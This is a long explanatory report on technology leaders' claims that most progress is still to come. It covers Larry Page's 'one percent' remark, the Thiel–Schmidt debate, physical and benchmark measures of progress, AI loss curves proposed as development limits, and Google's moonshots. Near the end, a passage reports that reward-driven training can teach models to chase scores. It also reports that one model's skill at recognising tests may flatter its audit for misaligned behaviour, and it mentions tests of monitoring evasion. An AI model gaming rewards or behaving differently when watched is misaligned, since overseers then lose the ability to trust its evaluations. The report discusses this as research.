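# Technology leaders' claims about how much progress is still to come

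## What do technology leaders mean when they say most progress lies ahead?

Founders and executives of technology companies often say that technology has so far achieved only a small part of what it could. This report calls such statements gap claims. In a much-quoted example, Larry Page, Google's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, put Google and the rest of its industry at one percent of what is possible. He was speaking on 15 May 2013 at Google I/O, the company's annual conference for software developers. Leaders of AI companies have since made similar claims, some about abilities of AI models that users never use and others about a century of progress happening in a decade. These claims assert different things, and only some of them could readily turn out to be false.

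### Page's one percent

Page spoke at the end of a keynote that had already run for about three hours. PhoneArena's *Google posts full I/O 2013 keynote video* (2013) reports that more than 6,000 people attended the conference and over a million watched on YouTube. Page told a story about his father, who once drove the family across the country to a robotics conference and argued successfully for his under-age son to be let in. He then discussed what technology should do for people and how little of that anyone had yet done.

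Reports of the remark differ. The Next Web's *Google CEO Larry Page speaks at I/O about competition and negativity* (2013) quotes Page as saying that Google and the industry were "really at only 1% of what we're capable of". SlashGear's *Larry Page Talks Simplicity In Future Technology At Google I/O 2013* (2013) has "only at one percent of what's possible", and PhoneArena's *Larry Page* has "only at one percent of what we can do". Business Insider's *14 Quotes That Show The Ambition And Genius Of Google's Larry Page* (2017) has the more tentative "maybe 1% of what is possible".

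Everyone gives the same figure, 1 percent, but they differ on what it is a percentage of. One version measures progress against what "we" are capable of, meaning what the engineers at Google and the developers in the hall could do if they worked on the right things. Another measures it against what is possible, which depends on physics and invention and is presumably much larger. Page had also used the figure six months before the conference, against another standard. "We're still 1 percent to where we should be," he told Fortune's Miguel Helft in a November 2012 interview, published the next month as *Larry Page on Google* (Helft, 2012). "Should" implies a duty, and Page went on to speak of a deep sense of responsibility to move things along.

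Page's one percent figure is probably not the result of a calculation, because it stayed the same when the thing it was a percentage of changed. He gave no method for it on either occasion. Even when Helft asked how he measured the speed at which Google got its own work done, Page mentioned a statistic on how often engineers checked in code, then said he put more weight on "just an intuitive feel". The one percent is best read as a similar intuition, a vivid way of saying that it is very early and we ought to be more ambitious.

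Dice's *Sorry Larry, Viciousness in Tech Is Here to Stay* (2013) quotes Page's more specific complaint that "we're still moving slow relative to the opportunities that we have". Page thought the industry was changing quickly but still had most of its progress ahead. In the same speech, he spoke of a rate of change not seen "since the birth of the PC", according to Digital Trends' *Larry Page talks about innovations, interoperation, technology in Google I/O keynote*.

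Page first blamed negativity for how little had been achieved. He said every story he read about Google was about Google against some other company, when "we should be building great things that don't exist". He added that the most important things are not zero-sum, meaning that one company's gain need not be another's loss. His example was instant messaging. Google had long offered to let its service exchange messages with others, and that week Microsoft had connected its email service to Google's chat without opening its own in return. Page told the audience he was "sad that the web is probably not advancing as fast as it should be" (TechRadar, *Larry Page*).

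He also blamed regulation. In remarks that VentureBeat reported, he said it had been the main obstacle to Google Health, the company's service for storing medical records. He thought that laws more than fifty years old could hardly be right for the internet, and he wanted places where technologists could try things out and see what happened. He also thought companies didn't plan far enough ahead. In an answer that appears in Gizmodo's *Larry Page Reminded Us Why We Love Google Today*, he said a one-dollar smartphone looks almost impossible, but someone planning over fifty years would invest differently and find a way to make one.

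The criticism came quickly and was mostly about how Page and Google behaved. Kopytoff (2013), in *Why Larry Page's kumbaya moment sounded hollow*, pointed out in Fortune the next day that Page had decried negativity and then, a few minutes later, accused Microsoft of "milking off" Google's work and said that Oracle cared more about money than collaboration. Microsoft replied that Google had sent it a legal demand that same day to remove a YouTube app from Windows phones. Other critics, quoted in The Week's *Why tech critics are scoffing at Google's Larry Page*, found it odd to hear a plea for originality from a company that had just unveiled a music subscription service much like Spotify's. The writer at Dice argued that companies exist to make a profit, so they will keep fighting whoever stands in the way of it, whatever a chief executive says on stage. If that is right, the obstacle Page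 named first is permanent. But neither Kopytoff nor Dice disputed the one percent figure, which they could hardly have checked.

### Fractions, stages, deadlines and rates

Page's remark is a gap claim expressed as a fraction, and Facebook has used the same fraction with its own staff. HuffPost's *Facebook's Analog Research Lab* describes a visitor to the company's New York office who was handed a little red book in the cafeteria. Its mottos included "The journey is 1% finished." Most of the fraction's appeal is that it sounds like a measurement, but a measurement would need a known total, and neither Page nor the red book gives one.

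Other leaders say their companies are at an early stage without estimating how much progress remains. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, used the phrase "Day 1" in his 1997 letter to shareholders, and it became the company's standing motto. Page made a similar claim a year after his I/O speech, writing at the end of Google's *2013 Founders' Letter* (May 2014) that the sixteen-year-old company was still "just scratching the surface of what's possible". Claims like these are the safest kind to make because they include no number or date, so a company can repeat them in any year.

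Setting a deadline makes a prediction riskier. According to a Fortune headline by Jake Angelo (16 May 2026), Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, expects AI to automate "all white-collar work" within 18 months, which means no later than November 2027. The headline may well compress what he said, but anyone can check in December 2027 whether AI has automated all office work, while there is no comparable test for "scratching the surface".

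Other claims are about how fast progress will come. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Because the prediction has numbers, it could in principle be proved wrong. But testing it requires agreement on what counts as a year of medical progress, how much progress people would have made without AI, and when sufficiently powerful AI first existed, since the five to ten years begin then.

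The precision of a claim about how much progress remains is a poor guide to whether anyone can test it. "One percent" is more exact than "within a few years", but the vaguer phrase can be checked once those years have passed.

### Not yet built, or not yet used

In all four forms, the missing progress includes both technology that nobody has made yet and existing technology that people do not use or use badly.

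Page freely mixed gaps where the technology was unbuilt with gaps where it already existed. Self-driving cars, one of his favourite examples, belonged to the first kind, because they were still a research project at the time. He had told Helft that a parking structure cost Google $40,000 per space, and that cars able to park themselves elsewhere would save the company hundreds of millions of dollars. In the I/O speech, he also said that people go hungry in a world with enough food because the world is badly organised, and that computers were not helping enough. In that case, both the food and the computers already existed. Google Health was similar by Page's account, since Google had made the product but the rules around medical data kept it from getting far.

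It is not always clear whether a leader is talking about unused potential or about technology yet to be built. *Google's Larry Page* (Lorenzetti, 2014) reports that in July 2014 Page said "we still feel computers are pretty bad" and described someone scrolling on a touchscreen phone in a bouncing car. He was bothered by how little knowledge people got out of their computers for the time they put in. This could mean that existing machines had unused potential, or that they were badly designed and somebody had to build better ones. Page seems to have meant the second, since he said it was Google's job to solve the problem.

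The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of claim call for different evidence. Judging a claim about unbuilt technology requires predicting what research will find, while a claim about unused technology is about the present, so one can compare what skilled users get out of a system with what everyone else gets. AI companies have recently relied on the second kind of claim, using the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what existing AI systems can do and what people actually do with them.

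When AI leaders talk about progress still to come, they also often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the singularity. AGI is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Definitions differ, so the same forecast of AGI can be right under one and wrong under another. Leaders mainly use AGI as a milestone to which they can attach a date. Some now also mention the singularity, a supposed point at which AI drives technological change faster than people can follow. This is more like an extreme claim about the rate of progress. It is hard to reconcile with a claim about what fraction of progress has been made, because people who cannot follow what happens past a certain point cannot say what share of the total came before it.

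### The case that progress had slowed

Ten months before Page's speech, others in Silicon Valley were saying almost the reverse. One was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first investor in Facebook, who debated Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, at a Fortune conference in Aspen, Colorado, in July 2012. Barnett (2012) published the exchange in *Transcript*.

Schmidt spoke first, for the optimists, and argued that the pace of progress was accelerating. He said globalisation had lifted a couple of billion people out of poverty, and almost everyone would soon have the world's information in their own language. He expected Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to hold for perhaps another decade. With genetic data and better computing, he said, people with a certain income could look forward to extraordinarily long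 and productive lives.

Thiel congratulated Schmidt on his work as "Google's minister of propaganda". He said American median wages had been flat since 1973, after rising sixfold in the previous forty years, a period that also brought the computer and the step from early aviation to supersonic jets. He pointed out that the Concorde had stopped flying in 2003 and said that, counting airport security, Americans travelled at about the speeds of 1960. Gains in farming had slowed since the green revolution of the 1950s and 1960s, he said, and energy was worse, a "catastrophic failure" (Fortune, *Thiel vs Schmidt*, 2012). He saw progress only in computers and finance, the "world of bits", and thought the government had more or less outlawed innovation in the "world of stuff".

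The wage argument is weakened by its starting date, 1932, which was close to the bottom of the Great Depression. Almost any series that begins there will climb steeply. Schmidt objected on different grounds. He blamed the stagnation on demographics, entitlement spending and bad government, which would make wages a poor measure of technology. Thiel answered that this conceded his point, because technology as powerful as Schmidt believed should raise living standards even under a mediocre political system. That is a fair reply to someone who says technology is transforming everything, but it shows only that improvements in technology were not reaching wages, not that technology had stopped improving.

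The exchange people remembered was about Google's cash, which Thiel put at roughly $30 billion to $50 billion at a time when interest rates were near zero. He argued that if technology were accelerating, Google should be able to invest all of it in projects that would return the money many times over. Google was letting inflation erode it instead, which Thiel took to mean that the company had "no idea how to invest that money in technology effectively". He also argued that Google was a bet that nobody would invent a better search engine, and that it could not return the cash to shareholders without admitting it was no longer a technology company.

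Schmidt replied that "there are limits that are not cash", and named recruiting, real estate and regulation. He also pointed to Google's Chrome, by then the most used browser, and its Android phone software. *Thiel v. Schmidt* (2012), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, credited both men with good points and awarded Thiel the "knockout punch" for the passage on cash.

Thiel perhaps drew his inference too quickly, since it works only if a lack of money is what keeps a company from pursuing its opportunities. A few months later, Page gave some evidence that money was not the obstacle. Google then aimed to put 70 percent of its effort into search and advertising, 20 percent into newer products and 10 percent into entirely new projects. Page told Helft that the last share would not grow however much he pushed, because it was difficult to get people onto "stuff that's really ambitious".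 This fits Schmidt's answer, but it is a chief executive's account of his own company, and outsiders can't easily tell a firm with no ideas from one that has ideas but nobody willing to work on them. What Google did with its money afterwards is a stronger test.

Thiel accepts much of the gap claim. He lists cheaper new drugs, supersonic travel, fusion and thorium reactors among the things that might exist but do not. He and Page both think the industry is moving too slowly, and both partly blame regulators. They disagree about whether technology companies are the right ones to close the gap. The claim that most progress lies ahead does not depend on how fast progress comes, so forty years of stagnation would not refute it, though it would count heavily against the predicted deadlines and rates of progress.

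### How common is the claim among AI leaders?

A few famous quotations cannot show how typical they are. Héctor Pérez-Urbina, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, tried to be more systematic in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025). He set out to find how far the most powerful people in AI show what he regards as excessive trust in technology to solve social problems.

His list of technology leaders started with the chief executives and chief technology officers of the five companies with the largest shares of the market for generative AI models (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic), including those of their AI and cloud divisions. He added Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, the top two people at the chipmaker Nvidia, and the managing partners of any of the ten largest venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, for a total of 19 people. In March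 2025 he searched for book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017, and found 32. He ranked the leaders by how much and how often they had written on the subject and took two texts from each of the top seven: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja.

Next he labelled the sentences. One label marks a near-utopian future, another marks technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress, and ten more mark related attitudes, with opposites for sentences that contradict them. A second set covers how a writer deals with worries about AI, from proposing a law to dismissing them. He counted each label per thousand words and gave it a weight of one, or two if he considered the idea central. A text's "adherence" is its points for the doctrine minus its points against. Suppose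 a 2,000-word essay has six sentences that call technology the driver of progress, at weight two, and four that overrate efficiency, at weight one. Per thousand words, that is three times two plus two times one, or 8 points. If the essay also has 2 points for dismissing critics and 5 points against the doctrine, its adherence is 10 minus 5, or 5.

He found the utopian future and the driver of progress used together in ten of the 14 texts. His main example is Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, in which Altman wrote that "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". The count has the advantage of not depending on the weights, but it does depend on one researcher's judgement of which hopeful sentences are utopian.

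The leaders differ widely. Andreessen's two texts are almost entirely one-sided in favour of technology. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy lean strongly the other way, and Khosla's 2017 essay is near the middle. *Machines of Loving Grace*, with its compressed century, belongs to a group that Pérez-Urbina calls benign, meaning very hopeful but also serious about risks and about remedies other than more technology. Scores rose between the first and second text for five of the seven leaders. He is cautious about that result because a safety speech and a manifesto have different audiences, and two texts per person are weak evidence of a trend.

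Pérez-Urbina's corpus is small, with fourteen texts by seven people he chose because they write a lot about the subject. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published nothing that qualified. He excluded speeches unless someone had published them as posts or articles, so even a recent equivalent of Page's keynote might not have counted. He chose the weights behind the adherence scores himself, and he did not test how the texts affect readers. He defined the doctrine as excessive trust before he began counting, but he did not ask whether the predictions are true, and their accuracy does not affect the scores.

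## Can anyone measure what share of possible progress has been made?

Nobody knows the total behind Page's one percent, because no list exists of every technology that might be possible. The best a sceptic can do is measure progress against a narrower total that somebody has quantified. Three candidates are the least energy that computing needs, which puts the share of progress already made at less than a thousandth of one percent; the work people now do for pay, which puts it at roughly 80 percent; and the predictability of written text, which puts it at about 97 percent.

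### The least energy a computer could use

Computers give off heat, and physics sets a minimum for some of it. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived that minimum in 1961 from the second law of thermodynamics, by which total entropy never falls. (Entropy here is the logarithm of the number of states a system could be in, multiplied by Boltzmann's constant k, which is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.)

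A memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Erasing the cell sets it to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves it with one possible state and an entropy of zero. The cell has lost k ln 2, so its surroundings must gain at least that much. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each erased bit.

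Nvidia lists its B200 AI chip as having a maximum power of about 1,000 watts and a speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Dividing the power by the speed gives 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, roughly 150 million times Landauer's bound. By that measure, the industry has made less than a millionth of one percent of the possible progress, far less than Page estimated.

The ratio is only rough, though, because one operation erases many bits. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes hundreds of logic gates, and an ordinary gate destroys information. An AND gate that outputs 0 could have had any of three pairs of inputs. If an operation erases a thousand bits (a guess at the order of magnitude), the ratio falls to about 150,000. The chip also spends energy moving data and keeping its signals well above the noise, and any practical machine will have to spend some energy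 this way.

A worse problem with using the bound as a total is that it applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation reversibly, by keeping enough information to run each step backwards, copying out the answer and then undoing its own work. Such a machine has no minimum energy per operation if it runs slowly enough. If engineers can build useful ones, energy efficiency has no fixed limit, and the percentage is meaningless. Even a precise figure would cover only the energy used in computation, which is a small part of what Page was talking about.

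### The work people do now

OpenAI's GDPval test, released in September 2025, uses a set of work tasks as the total against which to measure progress. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals took the tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and produced a finished version of each. Other professionals in the same field then compare a model's version with the human one without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. GPT-5.2 scored about 70 percent in January 2026, and OpenAI reported 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March. Models have improved a lot since then, so the newest may score close to 100 percent.

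That score doesn't show that most of the possible progress has been made, because even full marks would be a fairly modest achievement. A model would get full marks by matching an experienced professional on tasks that are already specified, need only a computer, and take a person about a day on average. The test excludes manual work and anything that depends on months of dealing with the same colleagues.

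A test drawn from today's jobs also can't include work that doesn't exist yet. If an economist had built a version of GDPval in 1900 from the occupations of the day, it would have had tasks for telegraph clerks, typesetters and grooms, and none on antibiotics, aircraft or software. A machine with a perfect score could have run much of the economy of 1900. But the test would not have measured how much lay beyond that economy, and a gap claim is about what lies beyond the present one.

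### Has AGI already arrived?

If progress is measured against human ability, the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, might at least mark 100 percent. Leaders disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI."

Huang was answering according to Fridman's definition of AGI. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Fridman had asked whether AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, and whether that might happen within five to 20 years. Huang thought it was possible already, and added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Later in the same conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". The two answers are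 consistent because building a company that is briefly worth $1 billion is a much lower bar than building one worth more than $4 trillion.

Other definitions give different answers for much the same technology. Kahn describes a framework by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Yoshua Bengio and others that compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten domains of intelligence. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind also list ten faculties, but a system would have to match the median person in every one, so it would fail if a single faculty, such as long-term memory, were weak. OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly had $13 billion in revenue and burned $8 billion in cash, so it had no profits to count towards the target.

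A speaker can therefore call AI "not started" or "finished" depending on the definition they choose. Some computer scientists suspect that companies like the term for that reason, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called it "a very sloppy term". Huang's statement would be easier to judge if he had named a company that an AI had founded and built. The lack of an example does not refute him, though, because Fridman asked only whether AI could do it.

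### The part of a text that nobody could predict

For language models, the total possible progress seems less subjective. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of making a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how these predictions are scored using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The pretraining loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each correct token, averaged over all the tokens in a text.

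If a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/4 and the next a probability of 1/2, the losses are 1.39 and 0.69, which average 1.04. Perplexity is the number e raised to the average loss, here about 2.8. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

No model could get the loss down to zero, because plenty of other words can follow "I really like". In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tried to estimate how low it could go. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

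L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited data. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text.

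Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The group's best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size trained on that much data, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, which makes the predicted loss about 1.94. Of this, about 0.25, or 13 percent, was reducible.

The sum also gives a share of progress. A program that gave equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens, about the size of Chinchilla's vocabulary, would have a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.4. Chinchilla's loss was 1.94, which is 97 percent of the way from 10.4 to the lower limit of 1.69.

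This was in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If 97 percent of the possible progress had already happened, nearly everything people now do with chatbots came from the last three percent, or from kinds of training that the loss does not measure. The calculation is correct, but a small drop in loss near its minimum can evidently make models much more useful.

The estimate of the floor, E, is also uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from one of the original paper's charts, fitted the same formula again and got different constants: E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. On those figures Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.16 instead of 0.25, so the estimated remaining distance shrank by more than a third with no change to the model. E applies only to one collection of text, one way of splitting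 it into tokens and one family of models, so it can't serve as a limit on AI in general.

### OpenAI's loss record

AI companies long kept secret their models' losses, which measure error in predicting text. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that modern AI mostly uses the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text, and that people should therefore watch progress on prediction.

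OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Growth in size alone is unlikely to produce such a bend. With Hoffmann's constants, halving the size penalty takes a model nearly eight times as large, and halving the data penalty takes about twelve times as much text. Steady growth should bring smaller and smaller gains, so something else probably changed.

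The steep part of the curve may reflect OpenAI catching up on a backlog, in which case it may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research producing results at once. The shape of the curve may also be an artefact of faulty measurement, a worry of the philosopher Toby Ord that Zvi Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small.

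机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two companies' curves, gives the figures Anthropic published on 4 December. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279 in the 23 months to February 2025, and from 0.250 to 0.225 in the seven months to November 2026, about 2.4 times as fast. Each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's progress also sped up in 2026 on a different test, which makes it a little less likely that the speed-up in OpenAI's curve is purely an artefact. Anthropic's curve bends less sharply, so gw's explanation of why OpenAI's bend was so sharp could still be right.

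Neither curve shows how much progress is left. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists an "unknown floor" among the difficulties with his measure. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 on OpenAI's code, and the company's best unreleased model in November had 0.732. Those results are compatible with a floor of either 0.70 or 0.30. If the floor is 0.70, OpenAI would have covered 84 percent of the distance from GPT-4o and, at the present rate, would reach the floor in about eleven weeks. If it is 0.30, OpenAI would have covered 28 percent and would need nearly three more years at the same rate.

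Knowing the floor would not help much either, because nobody knows which abilities lie between it and the current level. When the chart came out, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that no one had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on its vertical axis. Don't Worry About the Vase reprints his comment.

### Can loss serve as a speed limit?

Pachocki wanted to use the measure to set common limits for AI developers. He proposed that they agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. They could do this without knowing the floor. According to 机器之心's account of his argument, loss also has some advantages over ordinary tests. It sums up many abilities in one number, doesn't max out as benchmarks do, and can be measured early, before the riskier stages of training.

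Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is trained to repeat what scores well. His best evidence came from OpenAI's own models, which Anthropic had scored on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

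| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss but very different abilities. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concluded a model's loss indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

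In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tries to estimate the progress that loss does not capture. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier for such models (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If perplexity could improve no further, the speed of progress might therefore fall by half at most. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

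Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so a company could let it get worse, for example by changing how it ends a training run, and still sell an equally good product. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. They would want auditors to read the training code, but they still think a limit is better than none.

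Kaplan's remaining objection is about safety. If companies cannot improve pretraining, they will rely more on reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining did better in Anthropic's automated audits for misaligned behaviour. Scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). But the largest model was the best at recognising when it was being tested, which could make its score look better than it should, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. He would keep using loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

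Kaplan has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether loss can stand in for capability, because his table is hard to rebut. Loss is still useful as one limit among several, and Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" too.

### How fast is not how far

METR's time horizon doesn't require a known total of possible progress, because it measures tasks by how long they take people. Researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then run each model on the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. They fit a curve of success against task length, and the model's horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) explains the method using Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that the model has an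 even chance of succeeding at a task that would take a skilled person nearly five hours, not that it can work unattended for that long.

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. After METR's early 2026 update, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), finds that abilities useful in AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. One likely reason is that a horizon can be measured only while the test has enough tasks that the model fails.

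There is also a dispute about whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The measured rate of progress also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures, but none on a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

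If the 3.5-month figure is nevertheless right, models would reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, in mid-2028, just under nine doublings after Opus 4.5. That prediction can be tested, but it doesn't show what share of possible progress a working year would be, because the scale has no upper limit. Some tasks have taken thousands of people decades, and a task that no human could ever finish has no human completion time. Steady doubling also doesn't rule out a ceiling, because until growth starts to slow, it can look the same whether it is about to level off or will continue for a century.

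### Which gap claims could turn out to be false?

By 1950, new inventions would have cast serious doubt on a claim made in 1900 that 99 percent of possible progress was over. But neither great inventions nor a lack of them would refute Page's claim that most possible progress is still to come. Refuting it would require proof that a limit exists and that technology is already close to it.

Physical limits occasionally make it possible to measure the share of possible progress that has been made. Landauer's bound, for example, is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. A founder who promised ordinary chips a trillion times more efficient than today's would be wrong, because even an operation that erased a single bit would have to use less energy than the bound allows. A thousandfold improvement would not violate the bound, though engineering might still prevent it.

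Claims with deadlines are easier to disprove, as are claims about unused abilities, on which OpenAI has already compared its users. Huang's claim about AGI could also become easier to disprove if he and Fridman agreed on how much human help the AI may have and how long its company must stay worth a billion dollars.

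## How has the claim shaped what companies fund?

A founder who thinks most progress lies ahead has a reason to pay for projects that a more cautious company would turn down. Google spread its money over balloons, medicine and driverless cars, and Meta put a larger sum into the metaverse alone. Both are now spending far more on AI, but so are companies whose leaders have never talked much about the distant future. That makes it less clear that the same belief explains the AI spending.

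### Why fund projects that will probably fail?

In the letter that accompanied Google's 2004 initial public offering, Page and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, told investors that Google would fund projects with a "10% chance of earning a billion dollars", and that some of its bets might look speculative or even strange. People in the industry now call projects with a small chance of a very large payoff "moonshots".

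The letter didn't give a cost, so suppose each project costs $50 million and a company funds ten, spending $500 million. A 10 percent chance of $1 billion is worth $100 million on average, so the ten projects together are worth $1 billion. The company can expect to double its money, even though it expects nine of the ten projects to fail.

If the company was too hopeful and the real chance of success is a third of what it thought, about 3.3 percent, the ten projects are together worth $333 million on average, a third less than the company spent. The chance that all ten fail rises from 35 percent to 71 percent. The company breaks even on average if each project has a 5 percent chance, but few people can reliably tell a 3 percent chance from a 10 percent one for something nobody has done before.

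Companies are slow to correct this mistake through experience. A company that funds ten projects has a 65 percent chance of at least one success at the better odds and a 29 percent chance at the worse odds, so a founder with one big success could easily have poor judgement and have succeeded by luck.

The claim that most of what is achievable is still untouched supports only one of the two numbers in this argument. If it is true, there should be plenty of billion-dollar prizes left. But an investor could accept Page's one percent figure and still reject every project he proposed, because the figure doesn't make it any likelier that a particular team will win one of those prizes within ten years, or that the company that makes an invention will be the one to profit from it.

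Page also argued, in Google's 2013 letter, that making only small improvements "leads to irrelevance over time", because technology tends to change by revolution. He thought that a company with the right people and bold enough dreams will "usually get there", a much more optimistic view than the 10 percent figure from 2004. Even a failure, he added, will probably teach you something important. Those lessons could change the result of the calculation above, but at the worse odds, each failed project would need to yield something worth about $17 million, a third of its cost, for the company to break even.

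Lashinsky (2014), in *Dispatch from TED*, reports that Page used the idea of "additionality" in an interview at the TED conference that March. This idea values an effort by what would not have happened without it, so there is little point in building what someone else is about to build. "We look at things no one else is working on," Page said. This is a good argument about how to benefit the world but a weaker one about how to make money, because a field with no competitors may be either an overlooked opportunity or one that everyone else decided would not pay.

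That July, Page gave a more ordinary explanation. Lorenzetti reports him saying that Google's new ventures had all grown out of search. For example, Google added maps because people kept searching for places. This explanation fits some of the moonshots better than others. The internet balloons were at least aimed at the five billion people who, according to the 2013 letter, were not yet online and so could not use Google. It is hard to see how a company researching ageing grew out of search.

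### What happened to Google's moonshots

Google began selling Google Glass, spectacles with a small screen and a camera, in 2013 for $1,500. Many people disliked the idea of being filmed by a stranger's glasses, and Google stopped selling them to the public in January 2015, though it sold a version for factories and other workplaces until 2023. By then Meta was selling its own camera glasses, and Zuckerberg now says that Meta leads the industry in AI glasses. If he is right, Google correctly saw an opportunity that Meta took a decade later.

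Loon, the balloon project, failed as an investment even though the technology, which many people had thought absurd, mostly worked. Its balloons could stay in the stratosphere for months, they connected people in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017, and a commercial service began in Kenya in July 2020. Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015, closed Loon six months later because the team could not get the costs low enough for a lasting business.

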